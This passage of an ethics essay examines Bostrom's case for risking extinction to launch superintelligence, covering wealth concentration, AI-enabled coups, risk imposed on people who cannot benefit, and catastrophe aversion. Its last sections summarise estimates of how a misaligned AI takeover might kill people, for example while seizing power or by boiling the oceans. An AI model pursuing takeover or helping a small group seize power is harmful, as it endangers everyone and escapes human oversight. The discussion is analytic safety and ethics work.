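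These examples suggest that institutions matter at least as much as the source of revenue, but they are only partly reassuring about AI. Norway's example is reassuring mainly for countries that are already well governed. Oman's depends on the possibility of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to reduce.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution might become easier. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, and this incentive would matter less if machines did both. Trammell and Patel also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do harm even when nobody needed their work. The reader who replied to them finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons, for example, threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its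 citizens for this reason might prefer to have fewer of them, and the ability to do harm would also be a poor basis for a right to medical care.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz write that owners of industry had a reason to support public education after the Industrial Revolution because they needed skilled workers. They also write that most wages eventually rose. Owners of sufficiently intelligent machines would not need those workers, so they would not have this reason to support education. They might also use their wealth to resist taxes, although Korinek and Stiglitz think they would be wiser to share the gains than to provoke opposition to the technology.

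### Who controls AI now?

A few companies build the most capable systems, and people entitled to a share of their profits don't always have a say in how the companies are run. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its board, so the pledges could distribute a great deal of money without giving the recipients any control. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally planned to share its profits above a cap with the world, and later moved to remove the cap.

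AI companies also have new models before the public does, because they test them internally first. A company that kept its best model to itself, even for safety reasons, could use it to get further ahead.

Governments can also restrict access. In 2022, for example, the United States began using export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. For people in other countries, access to the best AI depends partly on a government they can't vote for.

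On the other hand, AI has spread fast. More than a billion people use it, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best commercial ones. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen steeply. But use is still uneven. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States and about 14% across the global South.

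### Is cheap AI a share in the wealth?

Cheap AI makes people better off even if they own none of it. Someone who gets good medical advice for free gains something that used to cost money, though official income statistics may miss it. Inventors of earlier technologies often kept only a small part of the benefits. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that railways carried, not to the railways' owners or engineers. If AI lowers the price of medicine, food and energy, even a fixed income will buy much more.

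Using AI is different from owning something that earns money. A translator with a chatbot can work faster, but so can every other translator, and customers can use the chatbot themselves. Once AI can do the whole job, access to it no longer helps the translator earn a living. Open-weight models don't entirely solve this problem, because running them still takes compute. In Restrepo's model, most of the income would go to the owners of compute even if everyone knew how to build the AI.

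Cheap services also can't replace things that AI can't make plentiful. Someone with a free AI tutor still has to pay rent. A person who depends on a service has no claim on it if the provider raises the price or withdraws it. A shareholder has at least a legal right to part of the profits, and can spend that money on whatever they need most.

How much the distribution of wealth matters for life extension depends on the price of treatment. If rejuvenation cost a few dollars a year, most people could probably get it without owning any capital, and the distribution of wealth would have little effect on the acceptable risk of extinction. If it cost thousands of dollars, many people would need capital or a government willing to pay.

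A fall in living standards would weaken the case for launching less than a loss of access would. If success made every year of life 20% less good, whether or not people were treated, the acceptable risk for someone with a 10% chance of treatment would fall only from 77% to about 72%. For someone with no chance of treatment, however, success would be worth 32 of their present years instead of 40, so they would be worse off even if the launch were perfectly safe. They would need at least a 0.74% chance of treatment to break even.

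### Seizure of power by a small group

Concentration could also happen suddenly and on purpose. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people might want power or wealth for its own sake, believe they would use it well, or fear that a rival would seize it first.

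Dictators now need other people to keep them in power. *AI-enabled coups* gives the examples of soldiers, who fight, and civil servants, who carry out orders. These people can refuse, so a ruler has to give them something in return for their loyalty. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed only the ruler would remove this check. Everyone else would then lose their political influence at about the same time as their economic value, and it might be very hard to get either back.

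*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI itself. It also describes the benefits that could be shared, including much longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. If treatment were as cheap as today's HIV drugs, a ruler with such resources could easily afford to provide it to everyone. Even a mostly selfish ruler might pay for that, but people would depend on the ruler's goodwill for as long as they needed treatment.

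Suppose that success has a 50% chance of leading to a seizure of power. If it does, everyone outside the ruling group lives for 40 more years at half their present quality of life, which is worth 20 years to them. Otherwise, everyone gets 1,400 years. Success is then worth 710 years on average to someone outside the group, and the acceptable risk of extinction is still 94%. If the chance of a seizure is 95%, success is worth 89 years and the acceptable risk falls to 55%.

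These figures assume that the worst a ruler could do is leave people with short, poor lives. A ruler with life-extension technology could also keep people alive against their will. If a seizure of power meant 1,400 years of life as bad as an ordinary life is good, a 50% chance of it would cancel out the whole value of success, and success would not be worth any risk of extinction.

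## Are people who bear the risk without the benefit wronged?

Philosophers debated whether life extension for a minority would be unjust long before Bostrom wrote about the timing of superintelligence. Defenders of life extension usually reply that treating some people is better than treating nobody, since those left untreated lose nothing. That reply is much harder to make about launching a superintelligence that could kill everyone, including people who would never have received the treatment.

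### Treatments for the few

According to Santa Clara University's *Radical life extension*, very rich people are funding the research and would be the first, and perhaps the only, people to benefit. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer*, the philosopher John K. Davis says it would be unjust for the rich to live decades or centuries longer than everyone else, partly because they would have more time to consolidate their advantages.

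Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, expected life-extending treatments to be expensive and to create "parallel populations" of mortals and immortals in the same country. The immortals could still die in accidents, and he cites an estimate, based on the death rate of 11-year-olds, that they would live 1,200 years on average. Harris thought this inequality undesirable but not a reason to withhold the treatments. He argues that nobody thinks doctors should let both twins die of cancer if they can cure only one, and that hospitals don't withhold kidney transplants until they can provide them for everyone. In his view, justice requires strenuous and realistic efforts to share a treatment fairly, but not a ban if those efforts fall short.

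Harris also doubted that anyone would face a simple choice about whether to extend life. Cures for cancer, heart disease and dementia would lengthen life as a side effect, and it would be hard to tell sick people that they must die because the only available cure would let them live to 300.

Davis's claim that no one would ban an expensive treatment because some people can't afford it is a little too confident. *Should Patients Be Allowed to Pay Out of Pocket?* examines a Dutch dispute about expensive cancer treatments, and one of the main arguments against letting patients buy them privately is that access should depend only on medical need.

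### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the general form of Harris's reply the levelling-down objection. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 40 years left. A safe treatment would increase Ann's remaining years to 1,400, but Bob can't have it. A ban would make them equal again by taking 1,360 years from Ann and giving Bob nothing. People who value equality for its own sake, whom Parfit called telic egalitarians, have to say that the ban makes things better in at least one way. Parfit's objection is that it's hard to see how a change can be better in any way if it's better for nobody.

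*Can Voluntary Health Insurance for Non-reimbursed Expensive New Treatments Be Just?* points out, in discussing similar cases, that telic egalitarians don't have to support the ban. They can think that equality matters but that Ann's extra years matter more. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they still give some weight to a benefit to Ann, and the ban benefits nobody.

### Davis's argument

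Davis (2018), in *New Methuselahs*, takes the people who miss out more seriously than Harris does. He divides everyone into Haves, who can afford life extension and take it, Have-nots, who can't afford it, and Will-nots, who could have it but refuse. Live Forever Club's summary of *New Methuselahs* sets out the main claims in his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Developing life extension would increase total welfare, unless each Have gained rather little and each Have-not suffered enormously.
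2. Life extension would nevertheless harm the Have-nots. It would distress them to know that other people could go on living, and it might make their own deaths worse.
3. Holding back the research would not harm the Haves, because they would be no worse off than they are now. The right against harm therefore favours holding it back, while rights to equality and self-determination favour neither side.
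4. A gain in welfare can outweigh a violation of rights if we would accept the risk of that harm for a chance of that gain, without knowing our own identity or position in society.
5. If we count all future generations, the gains to the Haves are large enough to outweigh the harm to the Have-nots. Research should therefore go ahead quickly.

Davis thinks the Haves would owe the others something in return. He suggests a tax on the treatments, or a much higher income tax on anyone who has lived longer than is possible without them. If it's impossible to provide life extension to all the Have-nots, he thinks they should receive some other compensation. But he doesn't think a ban would be justified even if many of the Haves evaded these duties.

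The second step includes a claim about what makes death bad. On a common view, death is worse the more years it takes from you. Davis suggests counting the years a person might have gained from life extension, multiplied by their chance of getting it. By this measure, someone with a 20% chance of 100 extra years loses 20 more years by dying than they would in a world without the treatment. Oddly, this means that people with a good chance of treatment bear a heavy extra burden, even though the chance is valuable to them, while people with no chance, who seem to have the strongest complaint, bear none.

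Davis's earlier paper, *Collective suttee* (2004), argued that the burdens on Have-nots were probably too small to justify denying other people decades or centuries of life. The title compares a ban on life extension to the custom of burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres.

An article by Davis about overpopulation shows how simply adding up years of life can go wrong. In the example described in Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells*, 17 people out of 100 want life extension and would each gain 500 years. The other 83 prefer an ordinary life of 100 years. Davis compares the 8,500 years at stake for the first group with 8,300 for the second, and concludes that a ban would cause a net loss of 200 years. By this method, the treatment would be worth having even if the other 83 people lost their entire lives. *New Methuselahs* gives separate weight to the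 right not to be harmed, which a total of years leaves out.

The fifth step is a problem for using the argument in Bostrom's setting. Davis relies on the gains of future generations to outweigh the harm to the Have-nots, but the person-affecting view doesn't count those gains. Have-nots might also make up a much larger share of people now living than of people over the whole of the future.

In a review of *New Methuselahs*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that a tax on "rejuvenated billionaires" would pay for everyone else's treatment. The figures support him if treatment is expensive. The entire wealth of the world's billionaires would pay for universal treatment for only a few months at $1,000 a month per person, but for decades at the price of today's HIV drugs.

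Agar also defends the objection that the money should go to more urgent needs. Davis had replied that this would be a fair demand of a "total planner", who distributes all of a society's goods, but that real politicians and donors control only a small part of them. Agar answers that we can still criticise how they use their part, just as people can say their country spends too much on its army without drawing up a complete budget.

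### Citizens with different lifespans

Harris and Parfit both assume that Bob loses nothing if Ann gets a safe treatment. Blake, writing in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* in 2025, gives a reason to doubt this. Democracy depends on citizens who listen to one another and sometimes accept less than they could get. Blake thinks they find this easier when they can recognise their own lives in other people's. Rich and poor people both turn 30 and 50, and they have similar ideas of what those ages mean.

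If rich people could expect to live to 160 and poor people to 80, a fiftieth birthday would no longer mean the same to both. Blake cites research suggesting that wealthy people are already prone to dehumanising explanations of poverty, and he fears that a large gap in lifespan would make them more likely to see the poor as a different kind of creature. He doesn't think this is a decisive reason to reject life extension, and he offers no direct evidence that gaps in lifespan have this effect, though rich American men already live about 15 years longer than poor ones.

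If Blake is right, a ban would do Bob some good, so it would not be a pure case of levelling down. His argument also makes Davis's compensation less dependable, because the Haves would have to support taxes for people they felt they had less and less in common with.

### When the treatment puts other people at risk

Now suppose that Ann's treatment depends on superintelligence, and that launching it carries a 10% risk of killing everyone.

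| | Ann's life expectancy | Bob's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 40 years | 40 years |
| Safe treatment for Ann only | 1,400 years | 40 years |
| Launch with a 10% risk, treatment for Ann only | 1,260 years | 36 years |

Stopping the launch would still deprive Ann of a great deal, but it would add four years to Bob's life expectancy, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. Bob would have the same complaint if he had never heard of Ann, so it has nothing to do with envy or the value of equality.

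Harris's examples look different once we add a risk of this kind. If the drug for the curable twin had a one-in-ten chance of killing both twins, a doctor couldn't defend giving it by saying that we shouldn't deny a cure to one person because another can't have it. Healthy people who donate a kidney face a far smaller risk of death, at most a few in ten thousand, and surgeons still need their consent. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also leaves out the risk to someone who can't benefit. In an ordinary bypass operation, the patient who might die is also the one who might recover, whereas Bob is more like somebody in the next bed who would die if the operation went wrong.

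Ann's gain is still far larger than Bob's loss. This might justify the launch overall, but Bob could still have a complaint. Killing one person to give their organs to five others would also save more years of life than it took, yet the person killed would be wronged.

In the second step of Davis's argument, the harm is now a risk of death, which is much worse than distress, so the right against harm has more force. But someone with a one-in-ten chance of being Ann, who would otherwise be Bob, might well accept the gamble, and the fourth step would then allow Ann's gain to outweigh Bob's right. Davis would presumably still want Bob to receive compensation. If the launch failed, nobody would be left to pay or collect it, so Bob could be compensated only if the launch succeeded, and the amount would have to be large enough to make up for the risk.

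### What could justify the risk to Bob?

Most defences of the launch say that Bob would benefit in some other way, so it's useful to know how large the benefit must be. Let *V* be the value of the life he has left, *x* the risk that launching kills everyone, and *B* the extra benefit he receives if it succeeds. His prospects don't get worse if (1 − *x*)(*V* + *B*) is at least *V*, which means that

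*B* ≥ *V* × *x*/(1 − *x*).

| Risk of extinction | Benefit needed, as a share of *V* | With 40 years left | With one year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5 months | 4 days |
| 10% | 11% | 4.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 100% | 40 years | 1 year |

The benefit could be a better life rather than a longer one.

Indirect benefits, such as cheaper goods and cures for ordinary diseases, could plausibly make up for a 10% risk even if Bob never got rejuvenation. They would be less likely to make up for a 50% risk, and he might not get them if he lost his income. Bob might also care about somebody who would get the treatment. Bostrom observes that old people often worry about their grandchildren and young people about their parents. If Bob's daughter were going to be treated, he might gladly accept the risk for her sake, but other people can't assume that he would.

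Even a sufficient benefit to Bob doesn't give anyone the right to gamble with his life. Patients have the right to refuse operations that would probably help them. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether he reaches 65. Haggstrom could object to that influence even if the gamble were a good one for him.

We usually justify traffic as **a system of mutual risks**. Drivers endanger one another every day without asking permission. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Accidents kill about one person in 7,000 worldwide each year, and even people who can't drive depend on ambulances and deliveries.

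The legal scholar George Fletcher focused on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two drivers do, but a pilot who crashes into a house must pay for the damage, because the homeowner posed no such danger to the pilot. Bob poses no comparable danger to AI developers either. He may have benefited from earlier technologies that put other people at risk, such as vaccines, but he would keep those benefits without the launch. To satisfy Hansson's condition, the launch would have to bring him new benefits at least as large as those in the table.

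**The danger of the status quo** is central to Bostrom's case. He responds to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally claim everyone dies if nobody does. But Bob will grow old and die whether or not Ann gets treated. The only present dangers that count for Bob are ones that superintelligence would remove for him too, such as wars or engineered pandemics. If nothing else in his life improved, a 10% risk from AI would be worth taking only if other disasters had at least a 10% chance of killing him at about the same time, and success would prevent them all.

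A developer might also tell Bob that somebody else will launch anyway. This defence doesn't require that Bob benefit, but it works only if the developer adds nothing to the total danger. It also can't excuse all the developers together, since the danger wouldn't exist if none of them launched.

Bob has less to lose if he is close to death. If he had only one year left, a 10% risk would reduce his life expectancy by about five weeks, so he would need a correspondingly small benefit to make up for it. He would still need some benefit, and it would be the same share of his remaining life as for anyone else.

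Harris, in *The Value of Life*, goes further and argues that people who want to go on living suffer a terrible injustice when their lives are cut short, however little time they had left. He imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students in their mid-twenties, with time to save only twenty of them. It would seem wrong for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!" One can accept Harris's view and still think that death takes less from someone who is about to die anyway, because a small loss can be an injustice, just as stealing the little a poor person has is still theft.

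### People who would die during a delay

Ann could have a complaint of her own. If governments held back superintelligence until everyone could share the benefits, some people who would have been treated would die before treatment was available. If a tenth of the 61 million people who die each year would otherwise have received life extension, about six million people would lose their chance of it in a one-year delay.

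Harris and Davis disagree about how serious this complaint is. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Harris regards saving a life and delaying a death as equivalent, so a duty to save lives is also a duty to extend them. On that view, holding back the treatment is like calling off a rescue. Davis's third step implies that the delay doesn't harm Ann, because she keeps the life she would have had anyway, while the launch would take expected years from Bob. Davis still opposes delay because he thinks it would postpone the day when treatment became cheap enough for everybody, as televisions eventually did, and reduce the number of people who benefit.

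What the delay achieves also matters. In the 40-year model, waiting a year would lower Ann's life expectancy from 1,260 years to about 1,230. If the wait ensured that Bob got the treatment too, his would rise from 36 years to the same 1,230. If it changed neither his access nor the risk, he would gain only about five weeks, because the danger would come a year later. Ann has a strong complaint against a delay that does so little for Bob, which is close to levelling down. But if she objects to a delay that would get him the treatment, she is asking him to give up nearly 1,200 years to save her 30.

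If the point of waiting is to make the launch safer, Ann's need for treatment gives her only a limited claim against waiting. We let ambulances go through red lights, which puts other people in slight danger, but we wouldn't let a driver expose every bystander to a 10% risk of death to save the patient inside.

Most of the people who died during a delay would be old, and some egalitarians would give their complaints less weight. *Healthcare Priorities* describes the argument that extending old people's lives increases inequality, since they have already lived longer than the young. Harris's fire example is meant to counter this kind of argument, but his students are all about the same age, so it is a weak test of how to choose between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

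Delays can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom points out that the people with influence over a launch may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so it could suit them to wait for decades. By then, a new group might be in charge with its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that it could happen if a single company or an international body controlled the timing. People close to death would then lose their chance of treatment with each postponement.

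## What if a catastrophe killed some people and spared others?

Bostrom adds in a footnote that *x*, the risk of extinction in his go/no-go model, could also stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". A 50% chance of extinction and a disaster certain to kill half of humanity both cause about four billion deaths on average. If survivors can expect 1,400 years, the average across everyone is 700 years in both cases. But in the disaster people don't share the same fate, since half of them gain enormously from an event that kills the other half.

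### The gamble and the sacrifice

A LessWrong reader thought this footnote undid much of Bostrom's argument, and compared two deals to show why. In the first, which I'll call the gamble, there is a probability *R* that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone gets a very long life. In the second, the sacrifice, a fraction *R* of people die for certain and everyone else gets a very long life.

The reader's first example was killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, so the go/no-go model favours it, though most people would find it horrible.

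The reader then argued that the gamble is no better, because survivors of the sacrifice could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble might leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse. Some people might still prefer the gamble because it exposes everyone to the same risk, but the victims of the sacrifice could be chosen at random. If the problem is that the sacrifice would separate people from those they love, whole groups of families and friends could be chosen together. The reader concluded that people who would accept the gamble must either be purely selfish or be willing to accept the sacrifice too.

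Besides raising the egalitarian objection to unequal outcomes, Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both led to the same deaths and years of life. This distinction is more useful to a government deciding whether to permit AI research than to a company deciding whether to launch, because few people would say a company was merely allowing progress if it knew its launch would kill half of humanity.

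The reader admitted overlooking inequality of outcomes, but didn't think it undermined the argument, which was also meant to apply to Bostrom's models of waiting. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 5% a year, the best launch date is almost nine years away, when the risk is still 32% and average life expectancy is 774 years. The reader complained that this is like working out the best time to do something horrible.

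The concession about inequality matters more than the reader allowed. The argument works only if the gamble is no better than the sacrifice, and inequality is a reason to think the gamble is better. A slight concern for future generations might not outweigh that reason, and people who count only those now living can't use that concern as a tie-breaker, as the reader does.

It's also unclear how much weight most people give to the survival of humanity as such. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, discusses whether there is a bigger difference between nobody dying and 99% of people dying, or between 99% and 100%. Philosophers who care about the long-term future usually say the second difference is bigger, because if the last 1% die, nobody else can be born. Psychologists have found that most other people say the first is bigger, at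 least until someone prompts them to think about the long term.

The reader does have a good point about imagination. A 50% risk of extinction is easy to treat as a number in a formula, whereas the death of every second person is closer to past events such as plagues and massacres.

### How much difference does inequality make?

Fleurbaey's criterion, which values each outcome at its equally distributed equivalent, separates the two deals. As before, remaining years of life stand for well-being and φ is the square root. The gamble leaves everyone equal whether it succeeds or fails, so at *R* = 50% its value is the plain average of 700 years. The sacrifice is certain to leave half the population with 1,400 years and half with none. Its value is

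(0.5 × √1,400 + 0.5 × √0)² = 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 years.

In general, the sacrifice is worth (1 − *R*)² × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *R* is below about 83%, whereas the threshold for the gamble is 97%. At the reader's figure of 97%, the gamble is worth 42 years and the sacrifice about 15 months.

Even so, a criterion by which killing four people in five would be acceptable hardly captures what the reader found horrible. One response is to give inequality progressively more weight by replacing the square root with a fourth root, a tenth root or a logarithm.

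| Function φ | Value of the gamble at *R* = 50% | Value of the sacrifice at *R* = 50% | Highest *R* for the gamble | Highest *R* for the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 700 years | 700 years | 97% | 97% |
| Square root | 700 years | 350 years | 97% | 83% |
| Fourth root | 700 years | 88 years | 97% | 59% |
| Tenth root | 700 years | 1.4 years | 97% | 30% |
| Logarithm | 700 years | 0 | 97% | 0% |

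With a logarithm, or with the function −1/*u*, one person with no years left reduces the value of the whole outcome to zero. The criterion then rejects the sacrifice at any *R*, even if it kills one person and gives eight billion others 1,400 years. This is too strict for most purposes, since we accept a few deaths from almost every large project.

The result also depends on counting only the years people have left. If well-being instead means the total length of a life, and everyone is now 30, then those who die get 30 years, the survivors get 1,430, and everyone would get 70 without superintelligence. The highest acceptable *R* for the sacrifice is then 91% with the square root and 42% with −1/*u*.

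Another response is that the horror has little to do with how years are distributed. Most people think it is wrong to kill someone to benefit others, an objection that no choice of φ can express. They would object to the sacrifice for that reason even if it left survivors and victims with nearly equal lifespans.

### One large disaster or scattered deaths?

Because Fleurbaey's criterion favors the gamble, it ranks a hazard that kills either everybody or nobody as better than other hazards that cause the same number of deaths on average. Many people have the opposite instinct and think governments should make a special effort to avoid large disasters.

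Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call this instinct catastrophe aversion, which they define as a preference for less variation in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of dying, and a survivor has 40 years left. The expected number of deaths is one for every hazard in this table, but the hazards differ in how Ann's and Bob's risks are connected.

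| Hazard | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die | Equivalent with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills exactly one of them | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10 years |
| Strikes each independently | 25% | 50% | 25% | 15 years |
| Kills both or neither | 50% | 0% | 50% | 20 years |

A catastrophe-averse person would choose the top row, because it can never kill both. Fleurbaey ranks the hazards in the reverse order. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is worse than one that may well kill nobody. He accepts that preferring a hazard that kills either everyone or no one is less intuitive, but attributes this to an "illusion" and points out that such a hazard gives the best chance of no deaths.

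In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney concluded that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance that both will die. Making Ann's death certain and Bob perfectly safe removes that chance while keeping the expected number of deaths at one. Someone who wants to avoid the larger disaster therefore has a reason to concentrate all the risk on Ann. Fleurbaey cites Keeney's result in support of his own view.

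The theorem assumes that people's risks are independent, which is a poor description of the risk from superintelligence. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, start with two people whose risks are independent, then extend their results to larger groups and to dependent risks. They consider only life and death, and find that this restriction makes it easier to respect concerns about both prospects and outcomes than Harsanyi's theorem might suggest. The extension to dependent risks is the part that matters for AI, because Ann's and Bob's chances of survival determine how likely each outcome is only if their risks are independent. Otherwise, the same chances are compatible with every row of the table. The gamble and a random sacrifice also give each person the same chance of dying, so nobody could tell them apart from individual risks alone.

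There are practical reasons both for and against having people share a fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. He thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same as if they split up, but nobody is likely to be left grieving. By contrast, the US president and vice-president travel separately so that one of them will be left to govern.

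The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives another reason to fear large disasters. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would deal with the larger threat first, because he thinks losing most of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. That seems right if the survivors would also lose their economy, their government and most of the people they knew.

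But this reason doesn't show that extinction is worse than a partial catastrophe for people now living, because nobody survives extinction to grieve or go hungry. The extra harm Sunstein has in mind is greatest when a disaster kills most people and leaves the rest to live with the aftermath. If future generations don't count, the president's reason for travelling separately is also much weaker, because extinction leaves nobody who needs a government.

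### What people choose in experiments

People asked to make such choices usually don't show catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys about risks to life. In 13 of them people preferred the more catastrophic risk, in three they showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. One survey asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

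Fairness seems to explain some of these answers. In another study, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Equal doses would leave every islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% but leave the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Ten deaths were expected either way, and the unequal division would make the total slightly more predictable, but all but one participant chose equal doses. When the researchers asked which option was fairer, the answers almost matched people's preferences.

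An older experiment seemed to show the opposite. Of 118 people, 100 approved of sacrificing one anonymous person to save 99 others rather than exposing each member of the group to an independent 1% risk of death. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 participants preferred to share the risk.

The closest match to the LessWrong reader's deals is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme, 400 of them die for certain. Under the other, there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 die and a one-third chance that nobody does. This is a choice between a sacrifice and a gamble with *R* at two-thirds, though without the long lives. 78% of people chose the gamble when the results were worded as deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when the same results were worded as lives saved. In a later version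 that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

Part of the horror of the sacrifice may come from the reader's description of it as killing 97% of people. Some people might feel differently about a plan certain to save 3% of humanity from a disaster that would otherwise probably kill everyone.

These surveys are weak evidence about superintelligence for other reasons too. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People also respond less to each additional death as the toll grows, which could make one huge disaster seem less bad than it is. Attitudes also vary with the hazard. A study of nuclear power found catastrophe aversion, whereas studies of road accidents mostly found the reverse. Superintelligence is unfamiliar and beyond most people's control, so it is probably more like a nuclear accident than a car crash.

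### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

Bostrom argues that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, a system with goals its developers didn't intend, could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. He cites, among other works, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI seized power, about 50% of people now living would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Those cases contribute about 26 percentage points to the expected death rate, so roughly half of the expected deaths happen in outcomes with survivors.

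Greenblatt considers three ways an AI takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill many people to win or keep power. They might then build so much industry that the Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. The third way, which he thinks is much less likely, is that they might want people dead for some other reason.

He expects survivors mainly because the AI could keep people alive with very little sacrifice. Protecting humans might delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and he thinks this would probably reduce the resources it could eventually use by well under a billionth. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough, and he puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. The AI might have picked up some concern for humans in training, or it might expect to trade with others who care about them, such as aliens.

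A slight motive could still fail if the AI was impatient, or if several AIs were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. It also wouldn't prevent deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people then, because it would be harder for it to win without killing them.

One reader liked the structure of this argument but strongly disagreed with its numbers, putting the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that instilling real concern would require alignment research to go very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover.

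Another LessWrong contributor expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost everyone. Across futures with and without a takeover, the contributor gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that humanity goes extinct or only a tiny remnant is kept alive, as if in a zoo. If there is a takeover, the contributor puts the expected share of people killed at about 89%.

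The contributor argues that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage from an attack, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. The contributor also compares AI takeovers to fatal airliner accidents. About half of those accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. An AI that turned against people might also be too irrational to notice how few resources sparing them would take.

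The comparison with aircraft is only limited evidence, because passengers are all in one place while the world's population is spread out. Disasters that kill some people and spare others do happen: the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. But neither involved an opponent that could keep looking for the survivors.

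All these figures are guesses that no experiment could test, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and very speculative. If the contributor is right, a takeover would nearly always kill almost no one or almost everyone, and Bostrom's all-or-nothing model is a good approximation. If Greenblatt is right, a takeover would be more likely to kill some people and spare others.

### Who would survive, and for how long?

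Who survived would depend on the type of disaster. In a pandemic, isolation helps a great deal. When influenza spread around the world in 1918, American Samoa closed its harbours and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Rich people could isolate themselves more easily from an engineered virus and would probably get vaccines sooner.

A war over AI might hit the countries leading in AI hardest, since their cities and data centres would be obvious targets. A large nuclear war could ruin harvests far from the fighting, and remote food exporters such as New Zealand would have the best chance of feeding themselves. Bostrom warns that AI could help people make biological weapons or start a major war even before superintelligence arrives.

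The survivors of an AI takeover are harder to predict. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a time, which would favour those willing to help it. He also thinks the survivors might live in shelters after the AI destroyed the natural environment.

Longer lives for the survivors are even less certain. After a pandemic or a war, people might still control a safe superintelligence that could treat them, but they might have lost the factories and hospitals they needed. After a takeover, rejuvenating people would presumably take almost none of the AI's resources. But an AI with only a slight preference for humanity to survive could satisfy it by letting people grow old and have children. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone is dead within 300 years, so his 75% chance of avoiding extinction doesn't imply that anyone now living would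 reach 150.

The next table shows the highest probability of disaster at which launching is still better than not launching, assuming that a launch either gives everyone 1,400 years of life or causes a disaster.

| Result of the disaster | Acceptable risk, plain average | Acceptable risk, square root |
|---|---|---|
| Half die, survivors get 1,400 years | 100% | 100% |
| Half die, survivors get 40 years | 98.6% | 97.8% |
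| Half die, survivors get 20 years | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Everyone dies | 97.1% | 97.1% |

How long the survivors live matters more here than whether anyone survives. If they get 1,400 years, even a certain disaster is better on both measures than everyone getting 40 years. If they get only 40, sparing half the population barely changes the acceptable risk, because 40 years is worth so little compared with 1,400.

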